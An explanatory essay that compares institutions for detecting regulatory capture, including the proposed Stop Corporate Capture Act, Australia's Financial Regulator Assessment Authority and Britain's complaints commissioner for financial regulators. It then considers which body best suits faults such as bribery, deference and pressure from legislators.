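
The Stop Corporate Capture Act would create a federal Office of the Public Advocate. It would also require anyone who submits a study to an agency to disclose who paid for it, according to Public Citizen's *Bill to End Corporate Capture of the Regulatory Process Gains Support*. Under the bill, courts would again have to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, according to *Stop Corporate Capture Act*, a summary from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. That provision is much more disputed than the others, and it makes the whole bill harder to pass.

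An advocate needs a proceeding to take part in, and isn't included in a phone call between a company and a director or in the meeting where staff drop a case. The public's interest can also be hard to identify. When the FDA considered the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, some patients wanted it immediately, while future patients had an interest in better evidence.

### Australia's periodic review

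Australia has come closest to building a Sentinel. A royal commission into misconduct in the financial industry recommended a permanent body to assess the country's two main financial regulators. These are the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices companies and markets, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers. That body, the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA), started work in July 2021. It has a chair and two other members, uses Treasury staff and can request information from both regulators, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2023).

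The FRAA judges how well a regulator works overall. Kavanagh reported in *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed* that it can neither order a regulator to follow its recommendations nor comment on particular enforcement cases. The ban on discussing cases protects regulators from political pressure over individual companies, but it also prevents the FRAA from publishing a finding that ASIC dropped a case as a favour.

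FRAA's first review, *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022), covered ASIC's planning, surveillance and licensing. The reviewers surveyed ASIC's staff and outsiders, and consulted other regulators, companies, consumer groups and academics. They found ASIC "generally effective and capable" in those areas. Hilder and Doherty (2022), in *First FRAA Review of ASIC released*, noted that the reviewers also saw a need for a "cultural shift".

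In July 2024 a Senate committee reached a much harsher conclusion about ASIC's investigations and enforcement, and recommended splitting the regulator in two. The FRAA had looked at different work, so the two conclusions don't strictly conflict. But a reviewer that leaves out enforcement is likely to miss the area where leniency matters most.

After the FRAA reviewed APRA in 2023, the government decided to make the FRAA's reviews less frequent. The royal commission had wanted a review at least every two years. A law that took effect in December 2025 changed the interval to five years and allows the FRAA to have no members between reviews. The Australian Government (2026) argued that longer gaps would allow more thorough reviews, give regulators time to act on them and save money. Opposition senators and the Governance Institute wanted to drop the change, according to ifa's *Maintain biennial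 reviews of regulators*.

Regulators need time to carry out recommendations, but an authority without members cannot follow up its last report or notice a new problem. The FRAA is waiting for a new panel before it starts its next assessments, which are due by 30 June 2028.

### Britain's complaints commissioner

Britain has an independent commissioner who investigates complaints about its financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England. Someone who thinks a regulator ignored a warning, for example, normally complains to the regulator first and can then go to the commissioner. The commissioner can recommend an apology, a change in practice or a payment. The regulator may refuse, but it has to explain why.

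The regulators used to appoint the commissioner themselves, with the Treasury's approval. A 2023 law gave the appointment to the Treasury, which removed a conflict of interest similar to the one in American agencies that choose their own IG.

The scheme helps to find ignored warnings, because the people who sent them have a reason to complain. But it excludes complaints about the regulators' rule-making, and if a regulator quietly does a company a favour, nobody may know to complain. Large failures have needed a separate inquiry. After the investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, the Treasury ordered an independent investigation of the Financial Conduct Authority. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, led it and found that the authority had not supervised the firm effectively.

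### Which body suits which fault

| Body | Who appoints its head | What it may see | What it judges | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | President or agency head | Almost all of one agency's records | Mostly conduct, sometimes performance | At work, with many vacancies |
| GAO | President, with Senate consent | Records across departments | Performance and spending, usually at Congress's request | At work since 1921 |
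| White House capture office | President, with Senate consent in Whitehouse's bill | All regulators' records, and sworn testimony | Conduct and policy | Never created |
| Sentinel | President, with Senate consent | Information from financial regulators and companies | Policy | Never created |
| Public advocate | Varies | Mostly the papers in a case | Argues about policy before the decision | Common for state utilities |
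| FRAA | Australian government | Information from two regulators | Overall performance | Reviewed each regulator once, and is waiting for a new panel |
| British complaints commissioner | Treasury | The regulators' files on a complaint | Conduct, but not rule-making | At work |

An IG is the best body to investigate **bribery**. The evidence is in emails, bank records and travel receipts, and an IG can subpoena many of these and bring in prosecutors. The Sentinel or the FRAA would probably miss a bribe unless it affected many decisions.

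IGs are also well suited to investigating most **conflicts of interest**, once an ethics office has set out what each official must stay away from. They are a poor choice if the official appoints the IG or works in the White House. Those cases need an investigator whom neither the official nor the President can dismiss, and American law no longer provides an obvious way to create one in the executive branch.

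Detecting **deference** takes people who know the subject well enough to recognize when a regulator has accepted a weak argument. A permanent expert body like the Sentinel is best suited to this, provided its members don't share the industry's outlook. Until one exists, an IG can survey staff about whether managers listen to objections, and a public advocate can make sure the agency hears the other side before it decides.

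GAO is well placed to investigate whether an agency lacks resources. It can compare the agency's staff and workload with those of other agencies, and it reports to Congress, which sets the budget. An IG can document the shortage too, but agency heads often ask for more money, and Congress may take a request more seriously from its own auditors.

No body is well placed to investigate **pressure from legislators**. GAO works for Congress, and an IG can see only the pressure that reached the agency. Bagley's office could look further, but a President would be tempted to use it to expose his opponents and protect his allies. The most practical remedy may be for each regulator to publish a log of every contact from a legislator about a particular company, and for its IG to check the log against phone and email records.
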